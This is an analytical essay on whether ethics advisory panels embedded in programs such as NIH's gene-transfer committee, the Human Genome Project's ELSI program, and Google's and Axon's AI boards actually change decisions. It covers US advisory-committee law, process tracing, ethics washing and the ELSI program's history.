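# Do embedded ethics advisory panels change the direction of technology programs?

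## What embedded ethics panels are and where they have been tried

An embedded ethics panel advises on the ethics of a technology program and is created, funded or housed by the organization running that program. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, created an early one in 1974 to advise on experiments with spliced DNA. The planners of the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, added another in 1989. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, has since brought in ethics advisers, as have companies such as Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. People still disagree about whether such panels change what their sponsors do or only make it easier to defend.

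Sponsors describe the panels as a way of steering the work. In *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024), DARPA introduced its first visiting scholar in the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of technology, and hoped that the scholar's work would inform and even improve its programs. Google expressed a similar hope about outside perspectives in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Some advisers report such effects. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. They were resigning because Axon had just announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting them.

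Critics answer that a sponsor who picks the advisers and the questions can later point to the panel as a sign of care, whatever the sponsor decided. After federal officials replaced the members of committees on vaccines and autism, Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science policy office, said the new committees were "used to certify policy actions the administration wants to take" (*Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, Scientific American, 2026). These are not ethics panels, but they have the same relationship to their sponsor. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who replaced the members, had called the old vaccine committee a "rubber stamp" for drug companies, so both sides accept that a panel can serve as cover.

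Others think the panels do very little either way. The White House called the science committees it closed "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" in a statement to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The closures were large. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 75 that the Department of Health and Human Services ended in 2025, out of 273. (Forty-nine of those were at NIH, where most had scored grant applications.)

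This testimony is weak evidence by itself. Sponsors and former members have reasons to overrate a panel, and an administration that is closing panels has reasons to underrate them. Even when a decision matches a panel's advice, the sponsor might have made the same decision without it.

### How they differ from other oversight bodies

Unlike free-standing commissions, embedded panels are tied to the program's sponsor, and this caused trouble early. In 1996 the chair of the Human Genome Project's ethics working group resigned over what she called interference by the project's NIH center. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) quotes the reply of Francis Collins, then the center's director, who denied keeping the group from stating its opinions but conceded "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

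A national bioethics commission is free-standing in that sense. It advises a president or a whole government, and the program under discussion does not fund it. Its members can therefore criticize the program more easily, but they often do so from a distance and after the plans have been made. An outside review of the genome working group, also in 1996, concluded that some of the group's policy work belonged at that higher level and recommended a new committee in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

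An institutional review board is a local body at a university or hospital that must approve each study on people before it begins. It checks whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether participants understand them, so it seldom considers whether a whole line of research should go ahead. The boundary between these boards and embedded panels is still blurry, because the university that hosts the board also does the research. Biosafety committees, which are also local, review issues such as containment and accidental spills. A regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is outside the program and has legal power to stop a trial or keep a product off the market. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), researchers who wanted to transfer genes into patients at the time had to go through all three,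 as well as NIH's own embedded committee.

In companies, the confusion comes mostly from the word "board". A board of directors governs the company and can dismiss its chief executive, but an ethics board has no such authority. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reports that Jeremy Gillula, an early member of Axon's ethics board, said the board's role was advisory and that it would not be able to affect policy directly.

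### The forms they take

The two agencies that sponsored the Human Genome Project reserved a fixed share of its science budget for grants for research on ethics, law and society. A working group of outside experts guided the grants and drew up policy options.

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (recombinant DNA joins pieces from different sources) reviewed the detailed plans, or protocols, for individual experiments. This arrangement creates a gate, where work cannot continue until a panel has reviewed or approved it.

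DARPA has attached advisers to individual programs, which suits an agency that starts about 50 programs a year in unrelated fields. It added the visiting scholar later, while considering how to bring ethical questions into the whole agency more formally.

Companies have mostly preferred an outside board that meets a few times a year. Axon's began in April 2018 with eight members. Segarra (2018) lists their backgrounds as computer science, policing, ethics, privacy and law enforcement. Google also named eight people to its council, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of a conservative think tank.

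| Panel | Sponsor | Years | Formal power | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project ELSI program | NIH and the Department of Energy | Working group 1989–1997; grants from 1990 | Steered ethics grants and proposed policy; no say over the sequencing | Remaining members resigned after an outside review; NIH still funded the grants in 2022 | Dolan and colleagues |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | NIH | 1974–2019 | Researchers had to submit gene transfer plans before enrolling patients | NIH stopped the reviews and gave the committee a new name and a broader, advisory task | Institute of Medicine; NIH |
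| ELSI advisers | DARPA | First visiting scholar in post by 2024 | Advice to programs | No end announced; DARPA was recruiting the next scholar in April 2024 | DARPA |
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | 2019 | Advice; no power over products | Google closed it on April 4, 2019, the month set for its first meeting | Google |
| AI Ethics Board | Axon | 2018–2022 | Advice, with a company promise to consult | Nine members resigned | Policing Project |

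Of the panels in the table, only the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had the power to stop work from going ahead. The sponsor or the members closed each panel that ended, and no court, legislature or regulator stepped in to keep one open.

### What "advisory" means in US law

Federal law treats almost any group, whatever its name, as an advisory committee if the President or an agency sets it up or controls it to get advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. This definition comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 after complaints that outside advisory groups had multiplied and that many worked without consistent rules or openness. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, report 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023.

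The current statute, U.S. Congress' *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), limits committees to serving "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or the President specifically provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about their advice. An agency can still make researchers wait for a committee's review, as NIH did with gene transfer, but an official makes the final decision.

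The official also does not have to respond to the committee. When a committee that advises the President publishes a report, the President has a year to tell Congress what action will follow or why none will. The Act does not require this of agency heads, and the NIH panels in the table advised agency heads.

Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that sets out its purpose, duties, costs and expected number of meetings. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* gives the 2023 charter of the successor to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which shows how much a sponsor can settle in advance. The NIH director appoints all of the members, up to 25, and they advise the director on the issues NIH raises. They meet about twice a year, at a yearly cost of roughly $205,000 plus $234,000 for staff. A majority must know an emerging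 scientific field, while ethics is on a list of subjects that the committee "may include" as needed. The committee could therefore satisfy its charter without an ethicist, although NIH did appoint people from bioethics and law.

The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee performs, and calls for safeguards against improper influence by whoever appoints the members. Agency heads still make the final decision on appointments unless a statute or presidential directive gives it to someone else. Courts sometimes enforce the balance rule. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's choices for the vaccine committee because they probably violated the rule, Scientific American reported. The department later rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus it on the risks of vaccines.

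The Act's other main requirement is openness. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), let the public attend, and keep detailed minutes. An agency head who wants to close a session has to give written reasons. A federal official must also approve each agenda and attend each meeting, and may adjourn it whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest. The sponsoring agency therefore controls when a committee meets, though outsiders can see most of what it does. Sponsors can also stop consulting their committees. Abrams cites research showing that the FDA consulted its committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and on 6% in 2021.

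Committees expire after two years unless the government renews them or Congress has set another term. Congress created more than 580 of the existing boards, and agencies cannot close many of those alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. NExTRAC had no such protection, and the government terminated it in June 2025 to cut costs. By September NIH had brought it back and called a meeting, according to NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025). Members of a panel that its sponsor can close and revive within a few months have some reason to be careful about what they say, though I know of nothing to suggest that NExTRAC was terminated because of its advice.

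The Act also does not cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee, committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, or groups whose members give advice individually. An agency can therefore consult several ethicists without a charter, a public notice or minutes if it asks for their separate opinions. Agencies that interpret this exemption too broadly can lose in court. In January 2026 a judge ruled against the Department of Energy, whose secretary had picked five researchers to review climate science in private.

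A committee that cannot make decisions can still influence them. The Healthcare Infection Control Practices Advisory Committee issued 540 recommendations before it closed in 2025, and by Abrams's account 90% of them went into federal guidelines. Those recommendations covered matters like hand washing and patient isolation, on which the agency wanted help. Advice to abandon a project is a harder test. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has sat on several committees, told Michigan Public about one that advised Department of Energy leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and said they reluctantly took the advice. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who served on NASA's astrophysics committee, remembered advice that was not followed, but thought it important "to get it down on record".

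Company panels have no equivalent of the Act. Google and Axon could choose their panels' members, meeting schedules and publication rules, and what they owed their advisers depended on what they had promised. Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's ethics board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that the board's operating principles required the company to consult it before going public with the drone plan. Friedman begged Axon's chief executive to do so, but the company announced the plan anyway, and within a week nine of the board's 12 members had left.

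## How to tell whether a panel changed a decision

Axon announced its drones despite its advisers' objections, so the board clearly did not stop the announcement. In most cases, a panel's effect is harder to judge because the sponsor and the panel end up agreeing.

A panel changes a decision if the sponsor would have chosen differently without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so people tend to count agreement instead. The *Help Page* for the FACA Database, the US government's online register of advisory committees, includes a request for the percentage of each committee's recommendations that the agency has fully or partly implemented. A committee can reach 100% without changing any decision if it recommends only what the agency already meant to do.

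Political scientists have the same trouble measuring the influence of lobbyists. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three methods. Researchers can check how close an outcome came to what a group wanted, ask people which groups they think were influential, or use process tracing, which follows a decision step by step from the request to the result. Dür finds faults in all three and recommends combining them. For a single panel, process tracing is the natural place to start because it examines how the decision was made.

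### Tracing one decision

1. Name the decision. "Did the panel make the program more ethical?" is too vague, whereas the files may well answer "Did the agency drop its plan to test the implant on soldiers?" It helps to pick the decisions before learning how they ended. Case studies lean toward the most contested decisions, as Dür points out, because those get the most attention.

2. Establish what the sponsor planned before it heard the advice. The best source is a dated document that somebody wrote for another purpose, such as a budget request, a draft protocol or a call for proposals.

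3. Find the advice and its date. A cause has to come before its effect. The guidance site BetterEvaluation gives this as an example of a "hoop test": an explanation that fails is out, and one that passes has only stayed in the running. The date on a panel's final report can mislead, since a member may have raised the objection at a meeting months earlier.

4. Find out what the sponsor then did. This means the experiment as the researchers ran it or the product as the company sold it. A promise to consider the advice carefully costs nothing.

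5. Look for other causes, especially law, money, staff protest and the press. Perhaps a new statute banned the work, or engineers threatened to quit. Each of these would have left traces, and they deserve as thorough a search as the traces of the panel. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, which lists seven steps for the method, makes the search for evidence of rival explanations a step of its own.

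6. Ask whether the change lasted. A sponsor can postpone a project until the panel's term ends, or give the work to a contractor whom the panel does not advise. A second look after a year or two will catch some of this.

Even a complete file covers only what happened with the panel in place. Wang (2026) explains that process tracing uses observations from one actual case to support a causal claim that seems to need evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The sponsor's treatment of similar plans before the panel existed, or a sister program that has no panel, can partly substitute for that evidence. Occasionally the file contains something better, such as a memo in which an official writes that she is canceling a trial because of the panel's objection. BetterEvaluation calls evidence this strong a "smoking gun". A polite letter thanking the panel for its input is only a "straw in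 the wind", because it fits several explanations.

Most files are incomplete. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that agencies' responses to advice were fully public for two of 20 committees and partly public for ten. Three of the 11 committees whose meetings the auditors examined had not produced the legally required minutes, and two of those three had settled their recommendations in closed sessions. The sample was too small and selective to represent all committees. Officials told the auditors that requiring agencies to respond to every recommendation could make them less receptive to advice.

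Missing records can also mislead a skeptic. Dür warns that a researcher who cannot find evidence for one link in the chain may take that as proof that there was no influence. If the panel met in private and nobody kept notes, its effect on the decision is unknown.

### The four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The sponsor carries out the plan it had before the advice | The earlier plan and a record of the work, which match |
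| Change of conduct | The aim stays, but consent, safety, privacy or other safeguards change | Versions of the plan from before and after the advice, and some sign that staff used the new safeguard |
| Change of direction | The program drops, refuses, postpones or replaces an aim or a line of work | The aim in an earlier plan or budget, its absence from later ones, and a check that the work did not move elsewhere |
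| Change outside the program | The panel's work alters law, professional rules or public debate, but not the program itself | A later statute, rule or guideline that cites the panel or copies its wording |

A change of direction needs the most careful search for other causes, because programs often abandon aims when money runs out or the technology does not work. A change of conduct can also become a change of direction if a safeguard is so expensive that nobody can do the work with it. A three-week wait for a new consent form is technically a postponement, but a trivial one.

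A panel that leaves a plan unchanged has not necessarily failed. It may have found nothing wrong with the plan, or it may have prevented a worse one. Dür describes a similar effect in lobbying, where lobbyists fail to improve an outcome but stop their rivals from moving it further from what they want. A panel could, for example, help a program manager keep a privacy rule that a superior wanted to remove, and the written plan would show no change.

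Changes outside a program are often easier to document, because laws and guidelines are public. RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* tracked how the president, Congress, professional societies and other countries responded to the 120 recommendations of a free-standing US commission. The same approach would work for an embedded panel. A citation shows that somebody used the panel's work, but a regulator may cite a panel to support a rule that was already in draft.

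### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence is dated minutes that record an objection, paired with a dated protocol that later changed on exactly that point. Letters and emails from the time, in which officials gave their reasons to one another, are the next best. A sponsor's published reply to its panel is weaker because the sponsor wrote it for an audience, and the sponsor's own figures on how much advice it followed are weaker still. The recollections of members and sponsors are the weakest evidence.

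Participants' accounts come last partly because both sides have a stake in the answer. Dür found that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that they were weak and the other side was powerful. People also forget, read later knowledge back into earlier events, and make a story out of things that had little connection.

Panel members probably overrate their influence more often than they underrate it. A member who objected to a plan and then saw it change may not know that the finance office had cut the budget, which could explain the change. Members also gave up their time for the work and would like it to have mattered. Surveys may also miss members who lost interest. When Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, surveyed people who had served on two US commissions, only five of 18 former members of the President's Commission of 1980–1983 replied.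 Gray took this as a sign that the staff, more than the members, had regarded the work as theirs.

The same survey contains a counterexample, though. *Protecting Human Subjects* had 37 citations in the Federal Register, the most of any of the commission's reports, and all of them came from a single recommendation that all federal agencies adopt uniform rules for research on people. But only two of the 14 members and staff who replied named the report as having had a critical impact on policy, and five said it was collecting dust. Gray suggested that the recommendation had been too easy to reach and had no "ethical bite". People seem to remember the arguments they cared about, which may not be the ones that affected policy.

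Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a panel member says the panel achieved nothing or an official admits that the panel forced a change.

### How advice can change a decision

A panel's influence is easiest to trace when work can't start until the panel has reviewed it. Researchers submit a plan, the panel delays it, and the researchers return a revised version, with a date at each stage. Even if an official makes the final decision, the delay gives the panel some bargaining power, because researchers will often accept a new safeguard to get started.

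A panel can persuade officials who are free to ignore its advice. An official hears an argument, agrees with it and acts on it. This can leave almost no trace, particularly if a panel member made the point over lunch and the official later presented the idea as her own.

Publicity works when open minutes or a critical report alert legislators, customers or journalists outside the program, who then put pressure on the sponsor. This makes it harder to separate the panel's influence from other causes. Press coverage is a rival explanation if reporters discovered the plan themselves, but it is part of the panel's influence if they were reporting the panel's objection.

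Resigning usually attracts more publicity than a report, and it withdraws whatever approval the members' names had lent the program. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they lose access to later plans. A believable threat to resign may achieve more than resigning, though outsiders are unlikely to hear of it.

The hardest kind of influence to see is anticipation, where researchers alter or withhold a proposal because they expect the panel to object. If the worst proposals never arrive, the panel sees only mild ones and approves nearly all of them, so its files make it look weaker than it is. Dür describes something similar in European farm policy, where officials are likely to allow for the farm lobby's reaction before they propose a reform, so the lobby may have little left to do.

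Kempner (2008) measured a reaction of this kind in *The Chilling Effect*. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked a group of NIH grants, most of them for research on sexual behavior, and a list of more than 150 researchers circulated. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none, so a count of canceled grants would show no effect. Yet of the 82 researchers who answered Kempner's survey, 17% said they had since dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7% said they had reframed theirs to be less sensitive.

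The percentages do not apply to ethics panels, because the pressure in that case came from politicians and only about half of the researchers replied. But the case does show that people can change their plans without leaving a trace in the official record. In their applications, 51% had removed words that might attract attention, the most common reaction, and most of them considered the edits cosmetic. One wrote about "women at risk" instead of sex workers. Researchers who face an ethics panel could do the same, and the panel would then read more carefully worded proposals for the same work.

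### The argument that panels only lend approval

Legitimation means that a panel makes a program more acceptable to the public without changing the program's decisions. Writers on technology companies call a broader version of this "ethics washing", which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would demand real concessions. Gray made a similar point in older writing on government advice, observing that politicians may create a commission as a substitute for action, and that giving a commission an unwelcome topic is a "painless way" to deal with it.

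Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A sponsor benefits when people believe it is careful, because critics and regulators are then more likely to leave it alone.
2. Having a panel creates much of that belief, since outsiders can see that the panel exists but can seldom see what became of its advice.
3. Following the advice costs the sponsor time, money or an aim it wanted.
4. The sponsor picks the members and the questions, and it may ignore the answers.
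5. So a sponsor can have the benefit without the cost, and many sponsors will.

The incentives are the same even if the members give honest advice and the officials sincerely intend to follow it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as ethics becoming a reputational asset "rather than a binding constraint".

The second premise depends on secrecy, so it holds better for some panels than for others. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) mentions that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions, which left outsiders with little evidence. Axon's advisers, by contrast, told the public why they were leaving. How well the fourth premise holds also varies, because US law puts some limits on how an agency may fill a committee.

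Some critics go further and say that panels do harm because they prevent regulation that would have changed the program. This is true only if regulators would have acted without a panel, a counterfactual that is at least as hard to establish as the panel's own influence.

Critics can also mistake agreement for influence. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* cites Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, on the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies. Ochigame wrote that its recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". Companies may have shaped the recommendations, or the two sides may have thought alike. Ochigame saw the process from inside, so the account is better evidence than a comparison of positions alone, but it is still one participant's recollection.

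Defenders of the panels reply that public trust is a proper aim if the sponsor earns it. Patients have good reason to avoid a trial whose organizers they distrust, and a review by people who might object justifies more trust. GAO says that advisory committees can improve the "quality and credibility" of federal decisions. A sponsor's gain from having a panel is therefore no evidence against the panel.

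This reply works against anyone who infers from the sponsor's benefit alone that the panel serves to legitimize the program, but it assumes that the review is real. We can test this assumption by looking at what happens after the panel objects to something the sponsor wants. If the review is real, plans the panel opposed should change or stop more often than plans it approved, and a sponsor that goes ahead anyway should give its reasons. If the panel only lends approval, the plans it opposed will go ahead much like the others, and the sponsor will keep mentioning the panel in public.

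This test does not work for a panel that never objects. Instead, outside reviewers could read the same plans without knowing the panel's verdict. If they object to many of the plans, legitimation is the more likely explanation for the panel's lack of objections.

### A worked example with 40 proposals

Suppose a panel reviews 40 proposals in a year and 15 of them change afterwards. The sponsor announces that ethics review improved 37.5% of its projects.

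Comparing the drafts then shows that nine of the 15 changes already appeared in versions from before the panel met, so the researchers had planned them anyway. A search finds no other cause for the remaining six. Four of these add safeguards, such as a clearer consent form, and two change the project's goals. The panel can therefore take credit for 6 out of 40, or 15%, made up of 10% changes of conduct and 5% changes of direction.

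*The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* divides lobbyists' success in the same way, into a baseline rate and the lobbyists' own effect, but finds too little evidence to do this for lobbying as a whole. The equivalent of the baseline here is the nine planned changes, or 22.5%. Even where the evidence exists, small numbers make the results sensitive to a single case. If a new law turned out to have forced one of the two altered aims, the figure for changes of direction would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

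By contrast, the figures rise if researchers also withheld some proposals because they expected the panel to object. Each withheld proposal is a change of direction that the panel caused, and it also adds to the total number of proposals. With *w* withheld proposals, the attributable share becomes (6 + *w*) / (40 + *w*), and the share of changes of direction becomes (2 + *w*) / (40 + *w*).

| Proposals withheld | Attributable to the panel | Changes of direction |
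|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| 2 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| 5 | 11 of 45 (24.4%) | 7 of 45 (15.6%) |
| 10 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The sponsor's headline figure stays at 37.5% however many proposals never reached the panel, because nobody counted them. If there were ten, changes of direction would be almost five times as common as they appear from the files.

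A panel's supporters need evidence for the number of proposals they say it deterred. A withheld proposal counts only if the researchers would have submitted it without the panel. It does not count if they withheld it because they ran out of money, or if they took the same idea to another funder. A confidential survey asking researchers what they left out and why would give a rough estimate, as would comparing the proposals submitted before and after the panel started work.

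The percentages also count all proposals equally. A panel that altered two proposals whose aims a reasonable reviewer would oppose did well if only three of the 40 had such aims, but it missed most of them if 20 did.

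## Paying for ethics out of the science budget: how the Human Genome Project's ELSI program was built

The Human Genome Project's ELSI program began on October 1, 1988, at the press conference announcing James Watson's appointment as head of NIH's genome office. Answering a reporter, Watson promised part of the project's budget to studies of the ethical and social effects of genetics. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. Eric Juengst, who ran the NIH side of the program from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson made the decision alone. He adds that the subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised as the scientists were, although people often credit Congress with the idea. Two official planning studies had described the likely ethical problems, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them.

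Watson's reasons were probably mixed. Juengst writes that many of the project's scientists had lived through the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA and saw public discussion as part of their job. There was also a selfish reason, since policies that protect people from the misuse of genetic information make genetic research easier to carry on. Kathi Hanna, a policy consultant who reviewed the program for the Institute of Medicine, reports in *Society's Choices* (1995) that some observers call the ethics funding an "unavoidable political tax" on the science, while people who had worked closely with Watson insist that he believed in it.

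Some of Watson's colleagues thought he was making trouble for himself. At a 1990 briefing, a senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidize the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists. Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag, and the official asked why he would put it on TV.

The Department of Energy (DOE), the project's other sponsor, had no plan to set money aside for ethics. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told a DOE official that a set-aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department hesitated for months, and Watson warned it that without ethics money "Congress will chop your head off". It then committed 3% of its genome research funding. The decision is unusually easy to trace because the department had no such plan before Gore's challenge.

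### What the set-aside was worth

The NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993 required NIH's genome center, renamed the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on reviewing and funding proposals about the ethical and legal issues. The center was already doing so. According to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, the share was 3% in fiscal year 1990, 4.7% in 1991 and an average of 5.1% from 1992 to 1995. The Act therefore did little to raise spending, but it made the money harder for a later director to cut. The Act protected only the grants. The program's outside advisers depended on the two agencies' administrative budgets, and no law required the agencies to keep the advisers.

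| Fiscal year | NIH spending on ELSI | Share of the genome research budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | 3% | Dolan and colleagues; NHGRI |
| 1995 | $6.3 million | About 5.1% | NHGRI |
| 2018 | $21 million | 5.4% of $391 million | Dolan and colleagues |
| 2021 | $23 million | 5.3% of $437 million | Dolan and colleagues |

By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH had spent over $58 million on ELSI and DOE $18.2 million, according to NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000). The program was the largest funder of bioethics research in the mid-1990s, but its spending was small by the standards of genomics. Juengst remarks that it had disbursed just over $10 million by 1993, about what one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year.

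### Grants for scholars, and a working group to guide them

Most of the money went to scholars outside the government, who proposed their own projects. Reviewers from fields such as law, philosophy and genetics judged each application, and then the genome center's advisory council reviewed it. After the first year, the center received about 75 applications a year and funded between a fifth and a quarter of those it accepted for review. By 1996 it had supported 126 projects and related activities.

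Juengst considers this system the program's main protection, because it keeps researchers about as independent of government influence as publicly funded researchers can be. Grantees could publish conclusions that NIH disliked, but nobody at NIH had to read or respond to them, and the results mostly appeared in journals and academic books. Hanna also points out that only people who could write a grant application could influence the research agenda. In the first round, nearly $900,000 went to eight projects, all led by white men at universities and policy institutes.

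The Joint Working Group advised both agencies. Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, chaired the group, which began with six other members from genetics, law and ethics. One was Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist skeptical of the whole project. A fellow member told Hanna that Watson had felt strongly about including him. The group suggested research topics, commissioned papers, and set up task forces on health insurance and genetic testing. It could also take its concerns to other agencies, as it did over job discrimination. It did not award the grants or have any say over the sequencing.

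The group's legal footing was weak. The members other than Wexler were technically temporary consultants whom the genome center's director could dismiss at will. Juengst notes that under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the group did not exist between meetings, and NIH formed a new one each time. Its meetings were open, but nobody publicized them. Members accomplished little as a body and worked mainly as grantees or task force chairs. Hanna found some of their names on funded projects but no sign that they had influenced the awards.

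Thomas Murray, a member of the group, warned in 1992 against misleading the public about what the program could do, "lest it let down its guard". He wrote that the group was not a regulator and could not exercise control in the public interest. Because he was a member, his account is good evidence that the group had little power.

### The question nobody could ask

In January 1991 NIH's genome center held a workshop to rank the social policy questions that most needed research. The top questions were when doctors should start using new genetic tests, how to keep results private, how to stop employers and insurers from discriminating, and how the project might affect ideas of disease and normality. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, observed that perhaps the most important question, whether the project should go ahead at that time, "received no priority rating". They found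 this unremarkable because they thought a project was not the right funder for an independent judgment of its own priority.

Juengst agrees, and explains how the remit led to this. The program assumed that genome research and the knowledge it produced were good, and studied how scientists could pursue them responsibly. That ruled out comparing the project with other uses of public money. It also left out the program's own effect on ethics as a field. Lander said the genome project was much more likely to distort research in bioethics than in molecular biology.

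Annas and Elias have a point, since few people would have believed a favorable verdict that the project had paid for. Still, the program's remit made it very unlikely to change the direction of the whole project, and its silence on whether the project should proceed is not evidence that its scholars approved.

Juengst thinks the grants partly made up for this. Scholars who began by studying the background of genetics ended up examining the project itself, including the metaphors its scientists used to promote it and their tendency to explain disease through genes. A geneticist called it the only federal science program he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Although it did not happen, Juengst even imagined such critics persuading Congress to stop funding the project, much as bad press about mass screening had helped end funding for a genetic services program begun in the 1970s.

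The working group also paid little attention to patents and scientists' commercial interests, concentrating instead on privacy, fairness and the safety of new tests. Commercialization was on the list of topics for grants, but Hanna found only one award, of $100,000, on the project's effects on science itself. Her count may be a little strict, since Juengst mentions a study of the project's impact on small laboratories. Robert Cook-Deegan, a member, told Hanna that the group had assumed other staff at the center were dealing with commercial questions. The genome project's first policy fight was then over patents on gene fragments, and its ethics advisers had not prepared for it. The fight set Watson against NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, and contributed to his resignation.

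### Where the program's independence gave way

NIH canceled a grant for a conference on genetics and crime after peer reviewers had approved it, then reinstated the grant after the affair became a national controversy. Juengst calls this the program's one embarrassing case of political interference and takes the uproar as a sign of how reliable peer review usually is. But peer review protected the grant only by making the cancellation damaging for NIH, which is weaker than preventing it, and scholars less willing to face controversy may have decided to study something else.

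The grants also came under less open pressure. Francis Collins, who took over the genome center in 1993, wanted the program to put practical matters first. Juengst reports that the staff then had to defend historical and philosophical studies at greater and greater length, even after peer reviewers had approved them. Juengst opposed the new direction, so his account is not neutral. But it fits the findings of the next group of advisers, who reported in 2000 that there was plenty of clinical and survey research but too few legal, historical and philosophical studies. They blamed the shortage partly on a long application form that was poorly suited to such work.

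Collins also wanted the working group to act more like a policymaking body. He funded two professional staff positions for it from the budget for his own new laboratories, and added clinicians, lay representatives and genome scientists. In 1995 the group elected Lori Andrews, a law professor, to succeed Wexler.

The arrangement broke down within months. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics, a subject about as sensitive as genetics and crime. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the center had interfered in the group's budget and position statements. She also said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote. Collins denied silencing anyone but accepted that the group's autonomy had limits. The sociologist Troy Duster, who filled in as chair, asked for independence from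 the center. He called the division of money between sequencing and studying its social consequences absurd, and suggested a 50:50 split.

In April, Collins and his counterpart at DOE, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. A law professor and a geneticist led it, and its members included a genome scientist, a professor of religion and the president of the Institute of Medicine. The committee reported in December 1996 that the working group's task was too broad for any single body. It also relayed "serious concerns" that the group lacked resources and independence, and that staff at the center had not shared essential information. The committee found strong disagreement about the last charge and chose not to settle it.

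The committee also objected to the group's place in the government. The task force on genetic testing, for example, was "a subcommittee of a subcommittee" of an advisory council at one agency, and of an advisory committee at the other. The committee thought the agencies and professional societies whose cooperation the task force needed would find it easier to work with a body that reported to the health secretary, so it wanted to move policy work to such a body. It also recommended better coordination across NIH and a smaller committee at the genome center to oversee the grants. The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the new structure, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

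### Two readings of the ending

Dolan and colleagues give two interpretations and leave the choice to the reader. In the first, the evaluation was a deliberate way to get rid of a group whose agenda no longer matched NIH's. The timing fits, since the sponsors ordered the review about two months after Andrews resigned. They also told the committee not to assume the existing structure was the best. The genome center had opened its own policy office in 1995, so it no longer needed outsiders for that work. The eight-member successor group was to analyze the grants and help plan future research, with no task forces or position statements.

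In the second interpretation, the policy work moved to places where it could achieve more. A House committee had asked for a separate commission in 1992, long before the dispute over an anthology. The evaluators took the complaints about independence seriously and wanted the new policy body to be as independent as a government committee can be. The health secretary chartered a committee on genetic testing in June 1998. Its successor, with a broader remit much like the old working group's, lasted until 2011, although it was housed in NIH's own science policy office.

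I think the evidence better supports the second reading of what the evaluators wanted, but that reading explains little about why Collins and Patrinos appointed them. Whatever their motive, the outside advisers closest to the sequencing lost their role in policy, and advisers further from the project took it over.

### Did the program need more power?

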